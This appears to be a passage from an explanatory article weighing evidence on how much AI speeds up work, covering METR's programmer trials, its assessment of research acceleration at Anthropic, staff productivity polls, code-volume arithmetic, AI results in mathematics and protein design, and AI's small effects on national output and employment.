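METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and some new participants. The 57 programmers, including 10 from the original group, worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

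| Programmers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the original group, later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits, later trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero change. METR thought AI was probably helping more than it had measured, because the programmers had become unwilling to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided listing tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it harder to recruit people who relied on AI.

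A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if participants leave out even a few tasks. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. Doing all ten takes 56 hours by hand and 20 hours with AI, a saving of 64%. If the programmer leaves the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

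Working time also became harder to measure because some programmers worked on something else while an agent was busy, or ran several agents at once. Some said the quality of their finished work, including how much documentation or testing they did, depended on whether they could use AI. One programmer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and people, and estimates a 20% speed-up. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high figure, so the estimate is better read as a test of how much the selection could matter than as a best guess.

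METR has considered several new designs. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop people from holding tasks back, but it would be less realistic than letting them work on their own projects. If each person had to use AI for everything or for nothing, even fewer people would agree to take part. Shorter trials with higher pay might help. As of mid-November 2026, METR's lists of publications included no newer trial of this kind. The more useful AI becomes, the harder it will be to find people willing to work without it, so the existing experimental evidence may remain the best available for some time.

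### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined company records that outsiders do not normally see. These included test results for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, surveys and the amount of code each team produced. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

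METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the index relies on item response theory, a method that places test-takers and tests on the same scale. A standard form of it is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

- *C* is the model's capability.
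- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty.
- *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

A computer finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

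An analyst can look for an acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before some date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's is higher because it includes new models the company hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, whose training ended between July and October.

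METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Steady growth in Anthropic's training runs could produce steady progress, but compute could only explain a near doubling of the pace if its growth had sped up, and METR could check the company's own figures for that. Compute probably still contributed to progress both before and after October 2025. METR's statement covers only training compute, so it is compatible with Imas and Garicano's explanation, higher spending and other inputs. For example, Anthropic could have spent more on staff or experiments.

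The share due to AI is much less certain. METR guessed about 80% after looking at the records and talking to staff, but it had no version of Anthropic without AI to compare against. It also thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. A better training method can produce an acceleration even if people invent it without AI's help. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration followed the arrival of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as models without reasoning training.

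Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people. It could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw signs that this might change soon. METR saw no sign of a serious shortage of compute, data or ideas in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during its visit.

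### Weaknesses in the estimate

Outsiders can't check the evidence METR found most useful, because Anthropic removed most of it from the public report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a good reason not to publish them, but it doesn't make the estimate more credible. A second outside team could examine the same data without publishing it.

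METR's result also depends on how it analyses the scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different reasonable choices. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

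The ratio also depends on the comparison period. If a company's scores rose by 10 points a year at first and by 19 points a year recently, the recent rate is 1.9 times the earlier one. But if 10 points was unusually slow and 14 would have been normal, the recent rate is only about 1.4 times normal. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

The index covers well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to work that a computer or a language model can grade. AI companies can train models directly on such work, so AI may be improving faster at it than at judging which experiment to run.

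Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturated, meaning that the best models answer nearly every question correctly. In the formula above, with *a* equal to 1, a model whose capability is 5 units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 99.3%, and one 6 units above scores 99.8%. A few faulty questions could therefore hide a large difference in capability or create a false one.

The estimate could also be too low. METR thought it might have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, or to cases where the index had understated how much more useful a model was in practice.

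Anthropic has been more cautious in public than in private about how much AI speeds up its research. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up the work, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

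### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR measured. In informal polls on Slack, people using the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company.

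In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asked for basic details of another survey, such as the exact question and how long people had spent answering it. The 2025 trial is a strong reason for caution, because its programmers got even the direction of the effect wrong. But Anthropic's staff aren't necessarily as mistaken, since they have far more experience and much better models.

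Records of code avoid relying on memory, but they have problems of their own. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day into its software as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa worked out what this could mean for research. In the simplest version, researchers used to spend half their time coding, and their output depends equally on code and everything else:

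researcher's output = √(code × other work)

If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The calculation assumes that thinking about what to test, reading results and talking to colleagues haven't become any faster, which limits the total gain.

Kwa found that if total code rises eightfold and researchers divide their time sensibly, a researcher's output rises roughly threefold, almost regardless of how well extra code can replace other work. If it replaces other work badly, researchers will spend less time coding and more time thinking, so AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive to produce eight times as much code. If it replaces other work well, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and each hour needs to be only about four times as productive.

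But a line of code written with AI may contribute less than one written by hand. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers added about 1.8 times as many lines to their projects when they could use AI, although the estimate was very rough. If the same held at Anthropic, the eightfold rise would mean a 4.4-fold rise in useful code, and a researcher's output would only about double.

Researchers also write code they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page for watching agents and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. AI may speed up such low-stakes work enormously while helping much less with the code that important experiments depend on. Allowing for that difference, Kwa estimated that output rose 2.3 to 2.7 times. People may also write more code because it has become more fun.

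Kwa's best guess was that coding agents had raised each researcher's output by about 2.5 times. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. He counted only help with code, so the true figure could be higher.

Even a large gain in researchers' output doesn't speed up AI research equally, because experiments need compute. Kwa cites a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that the pace depends on labour raised to the power 0.55 and compute raised to the power 0.45. If compute stays the same, this gives:

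| Rise in each researcher's output | Rise in the pace of research |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 2.8 times (Kwa's simplest version) | 1.8 times |
| 3.2 times | 1.9 times |
| 4 times (median staff estimate, March 2026) | 2.1 times |
| 12 times (average staff estimate, October 2026) | 3.9 times |

By this formula, METR's measured rate of 1.9 would correspond to a threefold gain for each researcher, even if AI caused all of the acceleration. The staff's figure of 12 would imply about twice the pace METR measured. The formula is only a suggestion, and research may yield smaller gains on the index as improvements get harder to find. Still, it shows how one company could produce eight times as much code and three times as much output per researcher while making twice the progress.

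### Where experiment and observation disagree

METR's later trial and Anthropic's records can be compared fairly only for late 2025, when both were under way. In the last quarter of that year, Anthropic's contributors merged 2.5 times as much code per person as before. By Kwa's simplest calculation, that corresponds to about a 1.6-fold increase in a researcher's output. In METR's trial, an 18% time saving means working about 1.2 times as fast, and a 4% saving means almost no gain.

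The trial's figure and the company's do differ, but by much less than the trial's figure and the 12-fold figure that staff reported. Known biases widen the gap. The trial's figure is too low because programmers held back the tasks best suited to AI, and the company's is probably too high because AI writes wordy code. Anthropic's staff may also gain more than the maintainers of old open-source projects, because the staff can use models nobody else has and write much of their code for new experiments.

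Most of the increase at Anthropic came later. Code per person reached 5.8 times the old level in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. No trial has covered those months, so the 2025 slowdown doesn't contradict METR's estimate for October 2026. The slowdown is better evidence that people can feel faster when they aren't, which is a reason to prefer test scores to staff polls, even recent ones.

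### Faster steps and more discoveries

A researcher can finish every step faster without discovering more. A commenter on Kwa's post said that AI let people test more product ideas, and more quickly, but that they found good ones about as often as before. Measuring AI's effect on science therefore requires counting results as well as the time spent on them.

In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR used public records to look for an acceleration in discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Anyone can inspect these discoveries, but counts of them are hard to interpret, because a minor bug and a famous theorem may each count as one, and an AI company can raise the total by choosing problems that suit its model. Their analysis also predates the main wave of AI proofs that autumn.

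Mathematics now has the strongest evidence that AI both speeds up steps in research and leads to more discoveries. Quanta Magazine reported in late November 2026 that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI. That figure shows how widely mathematicians use AI, but not how many results depended on it, because a disclosed contribution might be a routine calculation or the main idea. AI also settled problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, such as the Unique Games Conjecture. This is better evidence of more discoveries, because faster typing and easier literature searches can't explain it.

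Even so, nobody can yet calculate a rate of mathematical progress from those proofs. The number of solved problems depends on which ones the companies tried, and OpenAI released hundreds of results on a single day. A useful comparison would follow a fixed list of problems over several years, counting the problems that people and machines had solved and how often other mathematicians built on the answers.

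In biology, researchers still have to check much of AI's work in the laboratory. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Earlier work usually relied on specialised biology models, and some of those still supplied sequences and chose candidates here. Laboratory tests found evidence that designs bound to all five targets. UA.News, summarising a report in *Nature*, put the share of designs that bound at about 11%.

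Binding means that the designed protein sticks to a chosen molecule, which many drugs have to do before they can have any effect. An 11% success rate can be very useful if the tests are cheap. If each design had an independent 11% chance, a laboratory that tested 20 would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that bound:

1 − 0.89^20 ≈ 0.90

In practice the chance would differ from target to target, and designs for the same target could share a mistake. The result also doesn't show how much time the models saved, which would require comparing them with people or specialised models working on the same targets. A protein that binds its target isn't a finished discovery either, because it may fail to do anything useful in a cell, break down too quickly or harm the patient. Designing it sooner does little to shorten the years of testing that follow.

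AI can now do a step in protein research that used to need specialised software, but its effect on the number of new medicines is unknown. Researchers could measure that effect by giving AI to a random selection of drug projects and comparing how many in each group produce a drug that reaches patients. The trial would take many years, and by then the models in it would be long out of date.

### Effects on output and employment

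Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early in 2026 it was on pace to grow eightfold in a year. Much of the acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total, because Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. By November, growth was slowing.

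Revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, but it doesn't measure how much more they produce with it. It can understate the benefit because competition keeps prices below what the work is worth, or overstate it if companies are paying for experiments that don't succeed.

AI's effect on national output and employment was still small in 2026. This is less surprising given that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $100 billion a year by July, less than a tenth of 1% of world output. Even if their customers gained several times what they paid, economists would struggle to separate the effect from ordinary changes in growth.

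By the end of 2025, people did about 5.7% of work tasks with AI help. If AI cut the time for those tasks by a third, total working time would fall by less than 2%, assuming the tasks were of average length. Employers could use the time saved to produce more, so employment might not fall at all. Sharp changes in a few occupations would also be hard to see in national figures, because a firm that stops hiring junior programmers has little effect on a country's total employment.

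These figures don't conflict with METR's estimate for Anthropic, because AI companies can change how they work much faster than most employers. Small national effects are therefore weak evidence against an acceleration inside AI companies. Such an acceleration would be equally weak evidence that the rest of the economy is about to speed up.
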